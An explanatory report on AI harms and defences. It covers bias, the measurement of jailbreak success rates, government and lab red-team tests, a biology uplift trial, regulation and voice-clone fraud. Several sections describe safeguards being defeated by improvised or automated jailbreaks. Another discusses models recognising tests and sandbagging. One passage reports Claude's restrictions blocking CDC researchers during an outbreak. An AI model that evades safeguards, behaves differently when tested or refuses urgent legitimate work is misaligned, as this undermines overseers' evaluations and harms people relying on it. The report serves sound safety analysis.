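The same finished solution saves an engineer time and deprives a student of practice, so no filter can separate good help from bad here. A developer can build a study mode that gives hints, and Bastani and colleagues' results suggest that this works, but a student in a hurry can open an ordinary chatbot instead. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose "critical AI feedback", which would prompt users to remember and reflect, and encourage them to disengage. They acknowledge that companies have little commercial reason to do this.

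### Harms that begin with the training data

Some harms, such as bias, are already in place before anyone types a question. If 70% of the surgeons in the training text are men, a model that copies this proportion will write about male surgeons 70% of the time, and one that always picks the most likely word will do so every time. Each story about a male surgeon is unobjectionable, so the bias appears only when someone compares many answers.

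The same is true of decisions about people. In a 2024 study, Wilson and Caliskan changed only the names on otherwise identical CVs and had three language models of the time match them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons. An employer who saw one ranking would have had no reason to suspect bias. Yin's audit found that invented references in scientific papers, which can look like random errors, disproportionately credited men and already prominent scholars.

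Developers can measure bias with paired tests like these and reduce it through further training, but they have to decide what the right answer is. A model could reflect the current share of female surgeons or show equal numbers of men and women, and no measurement can settle which is fairer.

The use of people's work and personal data without consent is harder to repair. The copying happens before training, so the alleged wrong has already happened even if the model never repeats a sentence. In June 2025, a US judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Li and colleagues add that what looks like a single copyright violation today may contribute to a gradual loss of value for human artists.

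Technical defences could reach some of these harms but not others.

| Harm | What a technical defence could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats a protected text or someone's address | Remove duplicates and personal details before training; block close matches in answers | Passages that nobody listed or recognised |
| Use of work without permission | Exclude work whose owner has objected | Work already used, and owners who never learned of it |
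| Imitation of a living artist's style | Refuse requests that name the artist | Requests that describe the style in other words |
| Lost income for writers and artists | Nothing directly | The whole loss, unless someone pays them |
| Biased treatment of groups | Compare paired cases and retrain | Disagreement about what is fair, and groups nobody tested |

Excluding a work is most effective before training begins. Afterward, a developer can't simply delete one author's contribution, because training has spread it across the same parameters that hold everything else the model learned from millions of works. Retraining without the work would remove it, but few companies would pay to do that over a single complaint. Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model to stop it producing the material, but some of what it learned may remain.

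## How often do safeguards fail under test, and how much harm follows?

Some harms depend on a model giving an answer it is supposed to refuse. For these, testers can measure how often attackers get the answer, and with enough effort attackers usually do. There is much less evidence about what people could then do with it.

### What changes an attack success rate

Two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers worked under similar conditions. The rate rises with more attempts, as the prompt-injection tests showed, and with longer conversations, because an attacker can respond to a refusal. Skill also matters, since an expert may need hours to find an attack that would take a beginner far longer.

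Someone also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and the judge is often another AI model. Let a be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The published rate is then

a × s + (1 − a) × f.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks (s) and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes (f). If 60% of attacks succeed, the published rate is 56%. If only 1% succeed, the published rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. A judge's mistakes therefore distort the results of the best-defended models most.

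Judges can also apply different standards. One may count any answer that isn't a refusal, while another asks whether the instructions would work.

### Single prompts and conversations

In May 2026, the technology company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It compared 2,006 single prompts per model with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, and attacks in conversations succeeded 8% to 88% of the time. The table shows seven of the models.

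| Model | Single prompts | Attacks in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but worse in conversations, so a customer who saw only the single-prompt results could misjudge which is safer. Settings also matter, since turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, halved its failure rate in conversations.

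Amazon's three Nova models all did better in conversations than against single prompts. This is odd, because an attacker with several turns could always start with the best single prompt. It is probably because Cisco used different attacks in the two tests. If so, the rise from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4 doesn't measure the effect of conversation length alone.

The conversation figures are also percentages of attacks, not of conversations, and each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. Claude Opus 4.5's 11% could therefore mean that an attacker succeeded at least once in anywhere from 11% to 54% of conversations, depending on how the successes were spread.

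The 88% figure covers every topic in the conversation tests, though The Next Web reported it under the headline *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Cisco's researchers chose many prompts because they were hard to resist, and tested the models without the filters that companies add to finished products. Conley and Chang warn against reading the results as a rate of real harm.

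### Why fixed prompts can overstate safety

A fixed set of prompts makes it easy to compare models, but it becomes less informative once developers have trained on it. Suppose 10% of the prompts in a public test succeed against a model, and so do 10% of new attacks. If the developer then trains the model to refuse the test prompts, their success rate might fall to 1% while the rate for new attacks falls only to 8%. The test would show a tenfold improvement, but new attacks would succeed only a fifth less often.

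This can happen even when no one intends to cheat. Public prompts can end up in training data, and a company that always releases the best-scoring version will favour versions that happen to suit the test.

A model's general ability can also raise its safety score. Conley and Chang cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including fixed sets of attacks, closely track how capable a model is. Capability was less closely linked to resistance against attacks that adapt. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also found a weak link, with models' scores on a difficult science test explaining less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks from a public competition.

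In adaptive testing, the tester changes the attack in response to the model's answers. This gives a closer estimate of what a determined person could achieve, but the results are harder to compare across studies because they depend on the tester's skill and patience.

### The US government's covert tests

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, used both approaches in spring 2026. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok once each, using a scenario involving an explosive device for two of the chatbots and one involving an attack on the electrical grid for the other two.

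Brinsa (2026) describes the tests in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on GAO's report. The investigators posed as ordinary subscribers with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, using common ways of getting round safeguards, and obtained what they wanted from each chatbot in under 12 hours. They had planned to give up after 24 working hours.

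GAO considered information viable if a person could probably carry out plans based on it. The investigators checked whether they could buy the suggested materials, visited suggested locations, and consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander. They didn't build anything and couldn't verify every step. An attack based on viable information could still fail, depending on things like the police response.

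Four tests are too few to show that such attempts nearly always work. If each had a 47% chance of success, all four would still succeed about 5% of the time. GAO did not reveal which chatbot received which scenario, so readers can't use the tests to rank the companies. The companies have also changed their products since the tests.

GAO found that the chatbots could assemble existing information into a plan in hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved matters more for estimating harm than the failed safeguards. However, GAO's summary does not describe a comparison group that tried the same planning with only a search engine.

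### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025, it had found one in every system it had tested. An expert used a publicly known weakness to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system in 10 minutes. A system released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new method.

The improvement was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads AISI's red team, gave a time of five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

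More recent results suggest that at least some companies have extended strong defences beyond biology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT. The table also includes jailbreak costs from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

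| Tester and date | Target | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2024–2025 | Leading system, biology | 10 minutes |
| AISI, six months later | Another leading system, biology | Over 7 hours |
| AISI, reported May 2026 | Newest ChatGPT, hacking | About 6 hours |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 each |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak found below about $14,000 |

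The rows in the table come from different tests, so they don't show a single trend. The table also leaves out open models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose safeguards FAR.AI got past in 15 minutes.

Hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of safeguards as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star reports that the red team sent thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed chatbot until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. Account monitoring is more likely to detect thousands of prompts than a few careful ones, so a test that exempts its testers from bans would not measure part of a company's protection.

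### What a successful attack adds

Let a be the chance that an attacker gets the forbidden help, p₀ the chance of carrying out the harm without that help, p₁ the chance with it, and D the damage. The expected harm that the AI system adds per attacker is

a × (p₁ − p₀) × D.

An attack success rate estimates only a. For a sexual deepfake, p₁ is close to 1, because anyone who generates the image has already violated the victim. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so p₁ may be only slightly higher than p₀, although D could be enormous.

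Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

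The trial ran with the companies' safety classifiers off, so it estimates what a novice gains after getting past the filters, which corresponds to *a* = 1.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

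The number of people who completed the core tasks differed by one between the groups. The AI group did better at growing cells and finished that task about six days earlier on average, but the difference in completion among all participants could have been due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

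The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Even modest help to an attacker could matter if the possible damage is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that help raised a novice's chance of completing a weapon from 10 in 10,000 to 14 in 10,000. If the weapon would kill a million people, the help would add 400 expected deaths per attempt. The same increase in the chance of completing a $1,000 fraud would add 40 cents in expected losses per attempt.

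The participants' difficulties suggest why AI helped so little. In the DNA assembly task, models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

AISI found a much larger effect on written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment as people who had only the internet. Both findings can be true if AI is better at planning an experiment than at teaching someone to carry it out.

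### What the trial cannot show

The models in the trial are more than a year old. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people may have become better at using models. Hong and colleagues say their results should not serve as a worst-case estimate. OpenAI rates the biological risk of both GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.6 family as "High", according to The Next Web, but these ratings are the company's judgement about danger and do not measure what novices can do in a laboratory.

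The trial also provides little evidence about experts. They might gain more from a model than novices do because they can recognise wrong answers and ask more precise questions, but they can already do much of the work without one.

The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the necessary materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the steps into a complete project. The trial therefore measured individual skills, and a novice would probably be much less likely to complete a whole project alone.

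### Misuse outside the laboratory

The Next Web, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in summer 2025. Experts who read some of the conversations considered the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. This is evidence that safeguards failed, but not that anyone was injured, since The Next Web does not connect any of these users with an attack.

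The evidence of harm is stronger for hacking and fraud, where a computer can do more of the work. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and government-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. Like the incident databases, these analyses show that attackers use AI, but not how many attacks would have failed without it.

Lower costs can also lead to more attacks. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) cites an academic study that found generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95%. A criminal with a fixed budget could then send at least 20 times as many messages. The formula for harm per attacker would leave out much of this increase unless D included every message.

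### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 5% of real tasks but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 1%. If a later version recognises 96%, they will measure 0.2%, even though the rate in real use is still 5%.

Models are recognising tests more often, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this could cause testers to miss dangerous abilities. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page carried a headline that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. In April, AISI had run an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it.

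One worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test of dangerous abilities. Models can do this when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 test transcripts from before the end of 2025 and found no model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The search could only find intentions that the model had written down. AISI also tried reading models' internal calculations, which worked well for small models but less well for a larger one on a complex task.

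The bias does not always make a model look safer, and it may have made one look less safe in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise. A successful jailbreak still proves that the system can produce the forbidden answer, but a refusal during a test is weaker evidence because the model might have answered the same question from an ordinary user.

### Testing a component or measuring protection

After GAO's tests, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers and concluded that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policies. GAO judged the information its investigators had collected by the end to be viable for planning an attack. Both assessments could be correct, because a few bad answers may be enough for a dangerous plan, and acceptable answers can add up to one. But a company that reported only the 0.9% would be very misleading about how the test ended.

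Many evaluations score answers in this way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December. The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used. The index helps customers compare models, but a model could improve its score by refusing to give information found in every library, which would prevent almost no harm.

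Scores for over-blocking have a similar weakness. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. A test that weights all harmless prompts equally would count such a refusal the same as a refused homework question, although a delay during an outbreak could do far more harm.

To measure protection directly, researchers would have to compare outcomes with the safeguards on and off. Hong and colleagues could not make this comparison in their trial because everyone in the AI group used models without the classifiers. A third group using the normal products would have shown how much of the benefit the safeguards remove.

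To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between completion rates of 5% and 10%, such a trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. For common harms such as fraud, a company could instead introduce a new safeguard in some regions before others and compare the number of victims.

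## Why are known defences applied unevenly, and what else reduces harm?

A defence that does well in a trial prevents no harm at a company that doesn't use it. Developers know how to make models refuse requests for fake nude images of strangers, and some filters now add only about 1% to the cost of running a model, yet safeguards vary greatly between products.

### The incentive argument

A developer pays for a defence in computing, staff time, later releases and customers who leave after a wrong refusal. Much of the benefit goes to people who were never its customers. Let C be what the defence costs the developer, B the harm it prevents, and s the share of that harm the developer would otherwise have borne itself, through lost sales, damages or fines. Society gains whenever B is greater than C, but a developer that considers only its profits adopts the defence only if

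s × B > C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice-cloning company could prevent $10 million of fraud a year by checking that each speaker has agreed to the cloning, and that the check costs $2 million. If the company bears 5% of the losses, the check saves it only $500,000, so it doesn't run the check. If courts or regulators make it bear 30%, the check saves it $3 million, which is more than the check costs. Competition weakens this incentive because the company also loses revenue when customers switch to a rival without the check. A rule that covers both companies removes much of that cost.

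Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure and expect it to be worst when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out what profit-seeking companies would do when one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains over its fee, adds training of its own and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit is

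a + b / N^β,

where N is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b sets the size of the avoidable accident costs, and β sets how fast training reduces them. If b is 8 cents and β is 0.5, avoidable accidents cost 0.8 cents per unit with 100 training examples and 0.4 cents with 400.

The provider's training lowers every firm's costs, but the provider recovers only part of that gain through fees, so it may invest too little. The competing firms tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents takes sales from its rivals. Minimum safety rules raise investment in the AI model, but strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues had earlier found, using a model without competition between firms, that weak rules could reduce safety.

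Tsoy's result gives some reason to trust competition, but only for accidents that cost a firm money. A traveller who gets bad legal advice from a chatbot can complain to the agency or book elsewhere, but a stranger whose voice someone has cloned can't take business away from the cloning company. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

### Does the argument fit what companies do?

Several companies added safeguards only under pressure. xAI restricted Grok after regulators intervened, and Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors after families sued over self-harm. Others loosened their rules as evidence of harm grew. Strauss and colleagues report that Meta began allowing explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots after the Character.AI lawsuits, and that OpenAI lifted limits on depicting real people in its image generator.

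Safeguards vary even among companies selling voice-cloning products. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six of these products in early 2025. Four had no technical check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned, while the other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had taken steps to make unauthorised cloning harder. The companies may have changed their products since, but all six could have used such checks at the time.

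There is also substantial evidence against a simple version of the argument, since companies sometimes act to reduce risks even when they lose sales or have no legal duty to act. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Anthropic gave up sales by limiting its Mythos model to trusted partners such as banks and big technology companies, although it had added another 150 organisations by June, as Fortune (2026) reported. The safeguards against biological weapons that several companies introduced in 2025 mainly protect people who are not their customers. Twelve companies also published or updated plans that year for managing the risks of their most capable models, mostly without a legal duty.

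The argument is consistent with much of this. If investigators traced an epidemic to a chatbot, its developer could expect lawsuits, new laws and perhaps the end of the business, so s × B would be very large. Ten thousand small frauds, each committed with a tool that nobody identified, would cost the toolmaker almost nothing. On this view, companies should guard best against large, traceable harms and worst against small, scattered ones, which is roughly the pattern in today's products.

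Incentives explain less well why companies in the same position behave differently. Grok and ChatGPT compete for many of the same users under the same laws, but their safeguards against sexual imagery differed widely in January 2026. FAR.AI found a hundredfold range in the cost of jailbreaking leading models, which is also hard to explain by incentives alone. Managers' beliefs and the reputation they want for their company probably account for part of the difference. Stronger incentives should still help most at companies whose managers would not otherwise act.

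Lawsuits could supply such incentives, but a victim has to show who caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user may all share responsibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers would be too poor to pay damages. The obstacle is more often proving who caused the harm, especially when several AI systems contributed to it.

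### What the rules require

The EU AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties began must comply by August 2027. Every developer must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document their models. Developers of the most capable models must test them against attacks, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

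The Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or require a particular filter. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies. Separate provisions cover nudification tools and the marking of AI output.

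The United States has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

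| | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Developers covered | All that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI |
| Who checks | The developer first; the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself or through independent experts | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, and a board committee |
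| If a company fails | Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No legal penalty under the accord |

The accord originally had no dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They promise minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

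Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that an earlier presidential order gives national security agencies up to 30 days to examine powerful models before release, but that this review is also voluntary and does not let the government block a launch.

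The American government has some power over AI companies. Its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June. Its AI task force has also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, helps lead the task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A company that broke a public promise might therefore face consequences under other laws.

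Outside checks can reduce harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. It argues that independent auditors help because they do not share the developer's interest in a quick launch. But an auditor that the developer chooses and pays is less independent than a government tester, and may be reluctant to risk losing a large client. Publishing the findings or letting a regulator reject the auditor would reduce that problem.

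Both sets of rules leave gaps where much of the recorded harm occurs. The risks that Mascellino lists from the accord include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems, but not fraud, sexual deepfakes or emotional dependence. No specialist voice-cloning company, nudify app maker or Chinese developer of open-weight models has signed the accord. The EU's duties reach further, but when a fraudster uses a downloaded voice model, there is no provider for the Commission to fine.

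### Stopping a fraud when the fake is perfect

Some measures work whatever tool the criminal uses. Suppose a fraudster uses a video that a woman's grandson posted online to clone his voice, then phones her pretending to be him. The caller says that he has crashed a car and needs £6,000 within the hour, and he begs her not to tell his parents.

Listening more carefully would not help the target of a voice-cloning scam much. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. But the fraudster still has to keep the target on the line, get them to send the money and collect it from an account. Each step offers a chance to stop the fraud even if nobody recognises the fake.

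| Step | What could stop the fraud | How it could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The call | She hangs up and rings her grandson on the number she already has | She panics, or he does not answer |
| The payment order | Her bank shows that the account name doesn't match and asks what the money is for | The caller has told her what to say |
| The transfer | The bank holds the payment while she or her family checks the story | The payment looks ordinary, or she hands cash to a courier |
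| The receiving account | The other bank freezes a new account that suddenly receives large sums | The fraudster moves the money within minutes |

The call-back is probably the best of these, because the fraudster can imitate the grandson's voice but doesn't control his phone. If he can't be reached, a password agreed within the family can verify the caller instead.

British law helps with the later steps. Since October 2024, banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have good reason to suspect fraud. They must also reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Before this requirement, the bank holding the fraudster's account had little financial reason to look for it. The reimbursement rule raises s in the incentive formula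 for the two banks best placed to stop the payment. American law generally protects customers against transfers they did not authorise, but not against those a caller talked them into making.

Several imperfect barriers can together stop more fraud than any one of them alone. If, hypothetically, call-backs stopped 40% of such frauds, the sending bank 30% of the rest and the receiving bank 20% of what remained, about 34% would succeed (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). More would succeed if the barriers tended to fail for the same people, as they might for someone the caller has thoroughly frightened.

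Payment delays also bring back the problem of over-blocking. Because fraudulent payments are rare, most delays would probably affect honest customers, some of whom may be trying to complete a house purchase. Delaying only large payments to new recipients would reduce the disruption.

### How much do such measures prevent?

Fraud causes large losses, but it is unclear how much voice cloning contributes to them. In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses, and the Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in losses from impostor scams. Neither total separates out losses from cloned voices, and a victim may never learn whether the caller used AI or was a good mimic. Both totals also omit unreported fraud.

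There is little evidence on how well the remedies work. In the first three months of the British reimbursement rule, victims got back about 86% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. That is a large benefit to victims, but the figure doesn't measure whether fraud fell. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 20% fewer cases of this kind of fraud in 2024 than in 2023, while losses fell by 2%. The rule was not in force for most of 2024, so these declines can't be credited to it.

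Education has better experimental support. Burke and colleagues (2022), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, found that short online lessons made people less likely to fall for fraudulent investment offers, and that a reminder helped the effect last. But participants judged those offers calmly on a screen, so the result may not apply to a frightened grandmother who thinks her grandson is in a police cell. There seems to be no published trial of call-backs or family passwords against cloned voices.

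Bengio and colleagues class measures like these as "societal resilience", society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. In the Leeds case, a family password resists the fraud, a payment hold absorbs it, reimbursement helps the victim recover, and a new liability rule adapts the system. For biological attacks, the measures include screening synthetic DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early, stockpiling vaccines and strengthening international rules.

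They found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-related harm, and many of the measures are at an early stage. Measures can also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because staff could not get to work. Similarly, a fraud hotline would achieve little if nobody at the bank was available to stop the payment.

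Funding for societal resilience is small by the industry's standards. Britain's AI Security Institute offered a total of up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on resilience is only one of a range of causes the money is meant for.

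### What experts favoured in 2024

Because there are so few measured results, researchers have asked experts for their judgement. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts rated each measure against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. For each measure listed, the table gives the share of experts who agreed it would be effective, showing the lowest and highest figures across the four risks.

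| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering requests and answers | 51–84% |
| Training models to be harmless | 37–51% |

The experts had more confidence in outside scrutiny than in alignment training, which was already a standard defence. At least 91% considered every measure technically feasible, which suggests they did not think a lack of know-how was the main obstacle.

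The experts were judging ideal versions of the measures. They were told to assume that the law required each one, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. A voluntary audit with no completion date does not meet those conditions. Only about 8% of the experts worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what companies would find practical. Incident reports prevent harm only if someone reads them and makes changes.

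### Who should carry the burden?

One objection to call-backs, passwords and fraud lessons is that they make potential victims responsible for a danger that others created and profit from. Someone who forgets the password may be blamed for the loss. Public bodies also take on costs, as police investigate more cases and schools teach children to distrust familiar voices. Bengio and colleagues note that developers bear only part of the potential cost of AI risks and have limited incentives to invest in resilience, which leaves governments to decide how much of the cost to cover.

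The objection is strongest when outside measures replace a defence that the developer could easily have provided, and weaker when no developer can help, such as when someone clones a voice with an open model on a private computer. It also applies less to reimbursement, which moves the loss from the victim to the banks. But the voice-cloning company still pays nothing, and banks may pass the cost on to all their customers.

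Americans seem to expect more from governments and companies than from individual users. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked 960 people in the United States who should address the harms of generative AI. In their own words, 48.9% named government or regulators, 46.7% AI companies and 11.6% users, and some named more than one. Few mentioned auditors, whom the experts in the 2024 survey rated highly. Participants rarely raised malicious use unprompted, although it was the most common failure in the team's earlier study of incidents, where most of the harm fell on people other than the user. They might have divided responsibility differently if they had been reminded of voice-clone fraud.

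Lawmakers could make voice-cloning companies share the cost of reimbursement, but the bank would have to know which company's tool produced the voice. An audio watermark could identify the company if the victim had a recording and the watermark survived the phone line. Companies that marked their output would be easier to charge than those that did not, so the rule would have to require marking or charge every company in the market.
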